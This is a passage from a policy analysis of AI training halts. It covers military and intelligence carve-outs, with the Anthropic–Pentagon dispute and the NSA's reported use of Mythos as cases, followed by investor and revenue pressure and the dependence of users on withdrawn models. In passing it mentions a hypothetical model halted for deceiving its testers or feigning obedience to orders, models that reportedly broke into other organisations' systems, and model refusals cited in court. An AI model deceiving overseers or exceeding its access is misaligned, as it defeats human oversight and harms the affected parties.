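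US policy on military AI otherwise has large gaps. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, studies how Pentagon contracts with technology companies increasingly set the rules in place of laws and regulations, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", as Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026) reports. A halt that Larkfield imposed on itself would not make the army's use of Osprey unlawful, so such a contract might oblige Larkfield to keep supplying it.

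| Form | Example | Who decides whether military use continues |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | EU AI Act, Article 2(3); Council of Europe convention | The government that uses the model |
| Licence | US list of organisations approved for Mythos 5, June 2026 | A licensing official, who can add conditions or revoke permission |
| Gap | Pentagon contracts for "any lawful use" | The developer and the agency, when they negotiate the contract |

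### What agencies have done with Mythos and Astra

Anthropic named only 12 of the roughly 40 organisations that first got access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was among the unnamed organisations, and one source said use was spreading within the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. British intelligence officials have said they can use the model through the UK's AI Security Institute.

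The NSA seems to have begun with defence. It used Mythos on its own systems and then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Elsewhere in government, Mythos found flaws in classified systems during an authorised test, according to a US official cited in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*.

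By early June the agency was reportedly using the model for offensive purposes as well. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, guiding its use of Mythos and adapting the model to particular tasks. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. Nobody has publicly established whether the NSA used Mythos in live operations. TechRepublic describes the agency as only exploring offensive use, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report. Several other outlets relied on the same Financial Times article, so their coverage is not independent confirmation. If the report is right, an intelligence agency could use Mythos for the activity that had led Anthropic to withhold it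 from the public.

Much less is public about Astra. No public account appears to describe American military or intelligence agencies using the advanced cyber functions that OpenAI reserved for a small group of testers. The Pentagon signed a major AI agreement with OpenAI in May, according to TechSpot, but that doesn't establish that it has access to those functions. The UK AI Security Institute ran Astra with the model's cyber classifiers off, but it did so for testing, not to defend or attack a network.

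### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 that prohibited using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The US military put the company's model Claude into classified systems and reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

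Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" conflicted with both prohibitions, and Anthropic refused to drop them. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) explains that emails made public through the court case show the two sides arguing about these limits, not about whether the Pentagon could have Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since described the restrictions more broadly, telling CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Most accounts of the negotiations mention only surveillance and autonomous weapons.

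In late February Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon told its contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. President Trump separately ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to remove it from systems that already relied on it, according to HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site. After the talks collapsed, the armed forces still used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran.

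Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |
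| Must the supplier have bad intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |

Lin found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes her as accepting that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers. She objected to how the government had treated Anthropic.

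The D.C. Circuit judges mainly asked whether Hegseth's assessment of the risk was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded them. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission.

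Some of this evidence was weak. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of its model, after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

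On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request in a brief, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before producing the reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant one because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court appears not to have decided by the start of December, so the Washington designation was still in force.

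According to the official figure in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September, leaving about a tenth more than six months after Trump's order. The deadline may not have bound the government the whole time, since a California judge had temporarily blocked part of its action in March.

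The Pentagon has never fully explained why Mythos was different. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the ban exempted the NSA's use, and Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" in May. When asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or for anything Anthropic refused to allow, which left room for other uses. The administration was also divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was keeping its position despite the Commerce Secretary's remarks.

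### How far a developer can refuse a state

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over limits on use and did not involve a training halt. Anthropic was still training new models and wanted to sell them to the Pentagon with two restrictions. The Pentagon complained that it was too limited in what it could do with Claude. A developer halts training for a different reason, because a model is too capable or behaves badly. The case is still useful evidence because a developer with a halted model might also have to refuse the Pentagon.

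Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, and the government did not force it to supply Claude for either prohibited use. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller developer with one large government customer might not have survived the same treatment.

Refusal did less to limit the Pentagon because other companies were willing to sell to it. In May it made agreements with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. If Larkfield withdrew Osprey, the army could likewise turn to a competitor. The withdrawal would matter only if Osprey could do something that other available models couldn't, and in that case the government would try harder to keep it.

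The Washington ruling makes withdrawal riskier for the developer. The majority accepted that a supplier can be a security risk without hostile intent, because its product might refuse to work during an operation. A government could make the same argument about a developer that withdrew a model because of a halt. The former officials warned that companies cannot develop their products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may get them designated a security risk.

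A developer may also be unable to withdraw every copy. The government's concession about ClaudeGov suggests that Anthropic cannot change that model once it is running in a government system. If so, the company probably can't switch it off remotely either. During a halt, Larkfield could stop sending updates to a copy of Osprey on a classified network, but it would need the government's cooperation to remove the copy.

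### The argument for a carve-out

The case for letting a state keep a halted model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rival states will go on using comparable models.
2. Armed forces and intelligence agencies need the best tools to protect the country.
3. They can be trusted with a model that is too dangerous for the public.
4. They should therefore be free to keep using the halted model.

The first premise is plausible when one company or country halts alone. The NSA's reported reason for using Mythos is that adversaries probably have AI systems for cyberattack too, so an early advantage matters. The best open models are less than a year behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. A state can run an open model without anyone's permission.

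An international halt would presumably bind rivals as well. But if it stopped only training, each state could lawfully keep using the models it already had. A country that gave up Osprey would then face rivals still using their own models, though those might be weaker. The premise therefore supports keeping Osprey in service during such a halt, but not exempting the armed forces from the halt on training, because rivals would have stopped training too.

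Some evidence supports the second premise. Mythos found flaws in classified American systems that an enemy could presumably have found too. In their brief, the former officials similarly cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as a sign of what the country could lose by excluding Anthropic.

But it is harder to show that agencies generally need the best tools. The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work off Claude within months, which suggests that other models were adequate for much of it, or at least that officials thought so. The NSA kept using Mythos, which was far better at cyber tasks than the models on general sale. Agencies have the strongest case for using a halted model when older models can't do the task.

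This premise also depends on why training was halted. If Osprey was halted for deceiving its testers, it would be a poor choice for a command system, however capable it was. The Pentagon told the court it feared that a model might refuse an order during an operation. A model that pretended to have followed the order would be worse, because the commander might not learn of the failure in time to use something else.

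The third premise combines trust that an agency can protect a model with trust in how the agency will use it. An intelligence agency may be very good at preventing theft because it has secure buildings, isolated networks and vetted staff, but those precautions don't affect what the agency itself will do with the model. The tiers for civilian cybersecurity professionals are based on the assumption that users won't attack other people's systems without permission, but such attacks are part of the job for an agency with an offensive mission.

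Some of the harm could also be legal. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance even where the law might permit it, while the Pentagon wanted to allow every lawful use. A government can change its own laws and interpret them in secret, so a promise to act lawfully restrains a state less than it restrains a private company. In a treaty, the carve-out would apply to every member, so people who trusted their own intelligence agency with Osprey would have to accept that a rival's agency could keep its equivalent.

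### Why a state is a difficult customer

A state can do more harm with a dangerous model than almost any criminal. The NSA already collects intelligence from wiretaps, undersea cables and company partnerships, and it has skilled people to act on what a model finds. If Osprey produced a working attack, a criminal might not know where to use it, but an agency could combine it with what it already knew about a foreign power grid and do the same for many targets at once.

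Supporters of a carve-out can answer that states already have dangerous weapons and that international law governs how they use them. Courts and legislatures can also supervise an agency, but not a criminal gang. These are good reasons to treat a democratic government differently from a gang, but not to let it use the model without conditions. The international law that Recital 24 mentions predates models that can search thousands of programs for unknown flaws, and a victim may struggle to prove who carried out a cyberattack.

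Secrecy makes it hard to include a carve-out in a treaty. The public learned about the NSA's access to Mythos from anonymous sources. If the members of a treaty allowed military use but banned further training, each would need some assurance that the others' secret data centres were doing only what the treaty allowed. Inspectors who saw a military data centre drawing power could not tell from that alone whether its chips were running Osprey or training a successor.

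An agency that adapts a model to military work could honestly describe this as ordinary use, whether or not it involves training. Anthropic engineers at the NSA were reportedly customising Mythos for particular applications. Customisation may mean writing instructions and connecting the model to tools, which doesn't change the weights. It may also mean training the model on secret data, which a strict halt would prohibit.

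Continued military use could also create pressure to end the halt. Once an agency has trained its staff on Osprey and built it into operations, its officers have a reason to want a better version, especially if an adversary improves its defences. They can make their case in classified briefings that opponents of a restart never hear. This is a prediction, since there is no public example of an army or intelligence agency pressing a developer to end a training halt. However, the Pentagon's reaction to two limits on Claude suggests that it would resist a larger restriction.

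If the halt was international and well enforced, an agency with the strongest existing model might instead want it to continue to preserve its lead, since new training might help its rivals more. An agency whose model was behind would want training to resume.

### A carve-out for defensive cyber work only

A narrower carve-out would allow agencies to use Osprey only to protect computer systems, the use best supported by public evidence. It would exclude surveillance, weapons and attacks on foreign networks. However, an agency can turn a defensive mission into an attack.

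The NSA's tests of Microsoft's systems are a good example. Suppose an intelligence agency asks Osprey to look for flaws in a Microsoft product that its government uses, and Osprey finds a previously unknown one. The agency has Osprey write a working attack to confirm that the flaw is real. Up to this point, the work is ordinary defense. The agency can then report the flaw to Microsoft, which protects everyone who installs the fix, or keep it secret and use it to break into a foreign ministry that runs the same product.

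Osprey does the same work in both cases. Even a classifier that inspected every request and answer could not distinguish the two missions, because they differ only in what the agency does afterwards. A defensive carve-out would therefore need a rule about what the agency does with the results. For example, the agency might have to report every flaw to the software's maker within a week, and an inspector with a security clearance could compare the agency's reports with Osprey's logs. The agency could still exploit the flaw during that week, and its government would appoint the inspector unless the treaty provided otherwise.

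Larkfield could also give the agency only a list of flaws and repairs, as Anthropic does for customers of Claude Security. The agency's experts might be able to write an attack from the list, so this would slow offensive use more than prevent it. It would also be awkward for classified code, which the agency would not want to send to an outside company.

A general carve-out would avoid these difficulties because nobody would have to classify missions or inspect an agency's records. Officers could also use the model in an emergency without asking a lawyer whether the work was defensive. But in every country that belonged to the agreement, the carve-out would give a team breaking into a foreign hospital's network the same permission as a team repairing one at home.

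The arguments support a defensive carve-out better than a general one, provided the agency accepts a duty to report flaws and some outside inspection. If it refuses inspection, other treaty members could not tell which flaws it had not reported, so they would have to plan as though the carve-out were general.

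## Revenue and investor pressure to lift a halt

A company that sells a halted model may want the halt to end, as may an army that relies on the model. Continued sales reduce the company's pressure to restart by bringing in money during the halt, so it can afford to wait and to pay for the safety work that would justify a restart. But sales also add to that pressure because they help buy the chips that will train the next model, and the company may have ordered those chips expecting to have newer models to sell.

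### When sales ease the pressure and when they add to it

Sales ease the pressure when they cover most of the company's costs during the halt. Executives then don't have to choose between restarting early and running out of money. This is most likely when the company has few payments it can't cancel, its customers are satisfied with the model they have, and its rivals have to stop training too.

Sales add to the pressure when the company spends the money preparing for a restart. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, spends six months of income from its halted model, Osprey, on a data centre for training Osprey's successor. With each week of the halt, more of this expensive equipment can't be used for the training it was bought for. Larkfield could use some of the chips to run Osprey for customers, but only if enough of them want it. Long contracts for computing power add similar pressure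 if the payments rise faster than the income from an ageing model.

The balance can also change during a single halt. In the first weeks, Osprey may still be the best model on sale, so waiting costs little. After several months, rivals that kept training will probably have released better models, and Larkfield's payments will still be due.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's finances

Anthropic has published detailed accounts because it listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Most of the figures below come from its amended filing of 2 November, as summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

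| Measure | Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
| Run rate | About $68 billion | That quarter's revenue times four |
| Operating result, July to September | Loss of $567 million | Company filing |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8 billion | Company filing |
| Committed purchases and leases, nearly all for computing | $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months | Company filing |
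| Money raised at the listing | $107.3 billion, including a $26 billion private sale to six technology companies | Press reports |
| Value at the $83 offer price | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares not yet issued | Press calculation |

A run rate is current revenue scaled up to a year, and for a fast-growing company it can be far above the revenue it has actually earned. Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September was about $35 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the commentator thezvi. The company's shares also rose quickly, closing their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

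Anthropic could survive a halt of several months. Its cash at the end of September was almost twice what it had to pay for computing over the following year, and the listing has since added to it. The later payments are harder to meet. Spread evenly over a decade, the $895.4 billion total comes to about $90 billion a year, which is more than the company's run rate. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that the total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic may owe under contracts without fixed amounts. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, and a long halt would make that harder.

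Anthropic could cut only part of its computing costs during a halt. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that the company has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion in total, and owes most of it even if it leaves the computers idle. Its agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is more flexible, because either side can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027.

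Outsiders cannot scrutinise OpenAI's accounts in the same way because it filed for a listing confidentially in June. They have to rely on its own statements and on reports that often cite unnamed people. Reports also differ on why it has waited to list. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Altman signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead amid growing safety risks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to see how the market receives such shares. Both reasons could be true. OpenAI has no daily share price while it stays private, but its investors still expect a return.

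### What Anthropic told investors about pauses

Anthropic listed training pauses among the risks of buying its shares. It warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The company also acknowledged that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports.

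In the filing, Anthropic also acknowledged that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and that it might then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026).

Anthropic disclosed that it had already delayed the pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights against theft. It had also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after four of its models got into other organisations' systems.

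A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company would do. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits from shareholders who lose money. The warning could even make a halt easier, because anyone who bought the shares had been warned that one might happen. But it does establish that Anthropic regards a pause as a commercial cost. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models.

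Anthropic still sold about 980 million shares instead of the 825 million it had planned, at a price above its original range. Investors evidently tolerated a delay of about a month, at least from a company whose quarterly revenue had just risen by 47%. They could react quite differently to a six-month halt.

Commercial pressure can also weaken the restrictions on a model without ending the halt. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would reduce its revenue. A developer that depended on a halted model for income would have a similar reason to investigate slowly or to admit doubtful applicants to a restricted tier.

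### A six-month halt with and without sales

A worked example can show how much money is at stake in the choice between withdrawing a halted model and selling it unchanged. Suppose Larkfield halts training for 26 weeks, under these assumptions:

- Larkfield earns $150 million a week, of which a third, $50 million, comes from Osprey. Without a halt, this would stay level.
- Its costs are $142.5 million a week and do not fall during the halt. Computing accounts for $82.5 million of this, or 55% of revenue, the same share as at Anthropic in the first half of 2026.
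- If Larkfield withdraws Osprey, customers move 40% of their Osprey spending to its older model, Heron, and take the rest elsewhere.
- If Larkfield keeps selling Osprey, its income from the model holds steady for seven weeks and then falls by a quarter, because a rival has released something better.

The seven-week figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute, which found that the median lead at the top lasted about that long. The other figures are invented, so the table also includes a less favourable version of each choice.

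| Choice | Revenue lost in 26 weeks | Share of total revenue | Cash shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw Osprey; 40% of spending moves to Heron | $780 million | 20% | $585 million |
| Withdraw Osprey; no spending moves to Heron | $1,300 million | 33% | $1,105 million |
| Keep selling Osprey; income falls 25% after week seven | $238 million | 6% | $43 million |
| Keep selling Osprey; income falls 50% after week seven | $475 million | 12% | $280 million |

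The shortfall is smaller than the lost revenue because Larkfield would otherwise have made a profit of $195 million over the period. On these assumptions, continued sales almost pay for the halt. Keeping Osprey on sale would lose as much revenue as withdrawing it does in the first row only if its income fell by 82% after week seven.

The two choices also create pressure at different times. Withdrawal costs Larkfield $30 million a week from the first day, which gives its executives a reason to avoid declaring a halt. If Larkfield keeps selling the model, the halt costs nothing for seven weeks and then $12.5 million a week, probably rising as rivals improve. A developer that keeps selling a halted model is therefore most likely to want to restart training early some months into the halt, when its safety work may still be unfinished.

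It is hard to predict how quickly a frozen model would lose income. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last quarter came from models less than six months old. A company that released nothing new during a six-month halt would have no such models by the end. But Anthropic's customers had newer models to move to, and many would presumably have kept using the older ones if there had been no replacement. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the loss of revenue, which would probably be smaller.

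Cheaper models could also take revenue from Larkfield during a halt. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch estimate that open models, which anyone can download for free, are about four months behind closed ones. With that lag, they could match Osprey before the halt ended. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models went from 13% of text traffic in April to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers who need the best model seem willing to pay for it. Larkfield might keep many of those customers at first and lose them once a rival's model was clearly better. It might also have to lower its prices, as Anthropic did in September by 20% for its Opus models.

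The example leaves out growth, so it understates the loss a company like Anthropic would feel from a halt. If Larkfield had expected sales to grow 50% every quarter, its investors would count the missed growth as a loss even if revenue stayed level. An international halt would reduce that loss because rivals could not train better models, though they could still release ones they had already finished. Continued sales would then be more likely to ease the pressure to lift the halt than to add to it.

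A company with Anthropic's reserves could manage the cash shortfall. At its July to September revenue level, losing a third of revenue for six months would cost Anthropic about $11.3 billion, or 9% of the cash it held at the end of September. A smaller developer with little cash might have to lift the halt or find a buyer.

### How the companies have behaved under competition

Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026 and made a pause depend partly on its lead over competitors. The original commitment may not have been firm. itbb writes in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that the original policy only "implicitly" required a pause, though one critic reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company.

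A company may worry about competitors because it wants revenue, or because it wants safety and believes that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful developer. Both motives would produce the same rule, so the change doesn't show which one mattered more. The timing doesn't settle the question either, since Anthropic submitted its first confidential draft for the listing on 1 June, more than three months after the change. There is no public evidence that the planned listing influenced the change.

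Anthropic's statements since then are mixed. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace both training and deployment for as long as safety required, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and expects most such measures to apply across the industry. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the prospectus ties the company's success to having the most advanced models. Amodei's promise didn't specify a test result that would require a pause or anyone outside the company who could enforce one.

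Competition seems to have had a more visible effect on who could use Claude Fable 5. After the US government let the model return in July, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions on 8 July and instead charge $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. After complaints online, it extended subscribers' access to 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). It then announced that its more expensive plans would permanently include Fable 5 from 20 July, with a usage limit. Subscribers to cheaper plans got a one-time $100 credit.

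Willison (2026) argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol made the original plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. This is plausible, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July. However, Anthropic granted the first extension a day earlier, and complaints from subscribers may have been enough to prompt it.

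The case is also only indirectly relevant to a halt. Fable 5 had not triggered one, and Anthropic had wanted to limit access because it was short of computing power, not because of a new danger. It extended access without removing the model's classifiers. The case suggests that a company will change its plans within days to keep subscribers. A developer that had promised to restrict a halted model might feel the same pressure if a rival released an unrestricted model.

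Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back training to free enough chips to serve Fable 5. A training halt would largely remove this conflict. Larkfield could use its idle training chips to serve Osprey to more customers, earning money from equipment it had to pay for anyway. A halt could therefore increase sales of the halted model for a while, if there was enough demand and the safeguards could handle more users.

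OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence that a company can hold back a model despite commercial pressure. It delayed Astra's development in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, weeks before its planned release. OpenAI risked losing customers to rivals both times, and no government is known to have ordered either decision.

These delays don't prove that safety came first. OpenAI may also have feared lawsuits, stricter laws or damage to its reputation if another model misbehaved, and it kept earning money from models already on sale. Similarly, Anthropic's more generous subscriptions don't prove that it would put revenue ahead of safety in a dangerous case. A decision in which revenue and safety clearly conflicted would be better evidence, such as a company voluntarily withdrawing its best-selling model, or restarting training while its own tests still showed the original fault. Internal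 records of how executives made the decision would also help.

### What checks the power of investors

Anthropic's public shareholders have little formal power to end a halt. The company's seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many shares they own. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust's trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Investors who wanted training to restart could complain or sell their shares, but they could not outvote the founders or replace a majority of the board.

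Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives them a good answer to a shareholder who objects to an expensive halt. But it doesn't require them to choose the halt, and they could defend restarting training by arguing that staying ahead of less careful rivals also served the company's purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value the shares at less than those of an ordinary company because of this legal status.

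The Trust is a more direct check, but it chooses directors and does not decide when to train a model. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule it, and it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If the founders wanted to restart training, the Trust would have to be willing to confront them.

Investors without votes can still have influence. Anthropic may need to raise more money for its computing contracts, and new investors could ask how soon training would resume. Employees also own shares, and those other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A halt announced early in 2027 could lower the share price just as many of them were about to sell.

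Suppliers have even more at stake. Google and Amazon each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and both sell computing power to Anthropic and resell its models. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, bought shares in the private sale. A long halt could reduce the value of these companies' shares and their future sales to Anthropic. Strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, which limits their formal control, but Anthropic would still need their cooperation to delay or cancel an order.

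OpenAI has a non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and a Safety and Security Committee on its board. The committee can review management's decisions but not reverse them, so in a dispute over an expensive halt it would have to persuade the other directors. Its influence would depend on whether its members were independent of management and learned of a planned restart early enough to object.

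## User dependence and the cost of withdrawing a model

Customers may want a halted model to stay on sale as much as its developer does, because they have built their work or habits around it. A user's dependence on a model is what the user would lose if the model disappeared tomorrow. How often someone uses a model is a poor guide to their dependence on it. A person who asks Osprey, Larkfield's halted model, to draft letters every day could switch to another model in an hour, while a company that uses it once a month to run payroll might fail to pay its staff on time.

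### Four kinds of dependence

| Kind of dependence | What the user loses if Osprey disappears | Why the loss grows |
|---|---|---|
| Software built on the model | Programs that call Osprey stop or give worse results | Developers write more programs and tune each one to Osprey |
| Lost skills or staff | Nobody in the organisation can do the work unaided | People get out of practice, and the employer doesn't replace those who leave |
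| Security work | Flaws remain undiscovered or unrepaired | Teams plan around Osprey's speed, while attackers get better models |
| Personal attachment | A familiar companion or way of conversing | The user builds up a history with the model |

Suppose a company builds one program a week on Osprey, and its engineer needs two working days to move a program to another model. After three days of service, the company has almost nothing to move. After 26 weeks, it has 26 programs, and moving them takes 52 working days, or more than ten weeks. Two weeks' notice would be enough to move five of them.

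Lost skills take longer to restore than software. A firm that stopped employing translators would have to recruit new ones and teach them its business, perhaps while its competitors were doing the same.

This growth makes a temporary permission hard to revoke. Suppose a regulator lets Larkfield serve Osprey for six months. When Larkfield asks for a renewal, Osprey may be no safer than before, but refusing would now do more harm to the people who depend on it, and they can describe their losses in detail. The people whom a withdrawal would protect from an attack don't know that it would protect them. Dependence can also fall over time if other developers release models that do the same work.

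### Dependence on one model or on AI in general

If Osprey is withdrawn, its users can still use other AI models, so they lose the difference between Osprey and the best model still available to them, plus the expense and effort of switching. The firm without translators depends on AI in general, so Larkfield's older model, Heron, may be good enough for it. Most software could probably run on Heron too, after some adjustment. But Heron can't replace Osprey in security work if it misses the flaws that Osprey finds, and someone attached to Osprey may reject even a more capable substitute.

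Individuals seem to switch between assistants easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a user survey, found that 82.4% of 170 active users used at least two AI assistants, with an average of 2.83. The respondents were probably more interested in technology than the general public is. A second assistant that people use for some tasks also might not be able to take over the rest.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many providers. The share of firms using several models rose over time, but most firms still concentrated their use on one. The researchers interpret the use of several models as experimentation, which suggests that few of these firms had a second model ready to take over.

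Customers who do switch models may stay with the same developer. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which also uses OpenRouter data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew usage mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was an upgrade, however, and customers forced to accept a weaker model might turn to another developer.

Customers who switch providers in the middle of a long task lose a discount, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent the same conversation history to one provider that had it cached and another that did not. For a history of 100,000 tokens, the second provider charged about 25 times as much. The discount accounted for the whole difference, since without its cache the first provider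 would have charged more than the second. After a withdrawal, customers would lose the discount once and regain it when the new provider had cached the history. Rewriting and testing software would probably cost them more than the lost discount.

### Fable 5's disappearance after three days

Anthropic had been selling Claude Fable 5 for three days when it disabled the model on 12 June 2026 to comply with the US export order. Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m. Eastern time, and at 9:59 the script received an error. The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8, but the system did not forward the request to that model. A program written only for Fable 5 would have stopped working until someone changed the model's name in its code.

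Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian company Indusface, said teams lost access overnight with "no warning and no recourse", according to Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*.

Security teams complained most publicly. Two days after the order, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to the administration that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports a warning from Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, that the suspension would cut short early experiments with Mythos and that such a blunt restriction could push people towards workarounds that are harder to see. These are real harms, but mostly lost chances to find flaws rather than failures of systems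 that people relied on.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order did not affect the company's other models, so customers could continue much of their work. Opus 4.8 was not a full replacement. Early customers quoted in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said the new model could handle long coding tasks that earlier ones could not. But most customers were working without that ability a week before the order.

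Three days is too short for a firm to dismiss its translators or for an engineer to forget how to program. Customers also had little reason to switch permanently to another model, since Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access. The episode is therefore useful evidence about sudden disconnection, but weak evidence about the effects of withdrawing a model after a year. Some security teams had used Mythos Preview since April, so their complaints are slightly better evidence of dependence.

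*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users said the model had got worse under its stricter classifier. Developers whose software had worked with Fable 5 in June might have had to retest it in July.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

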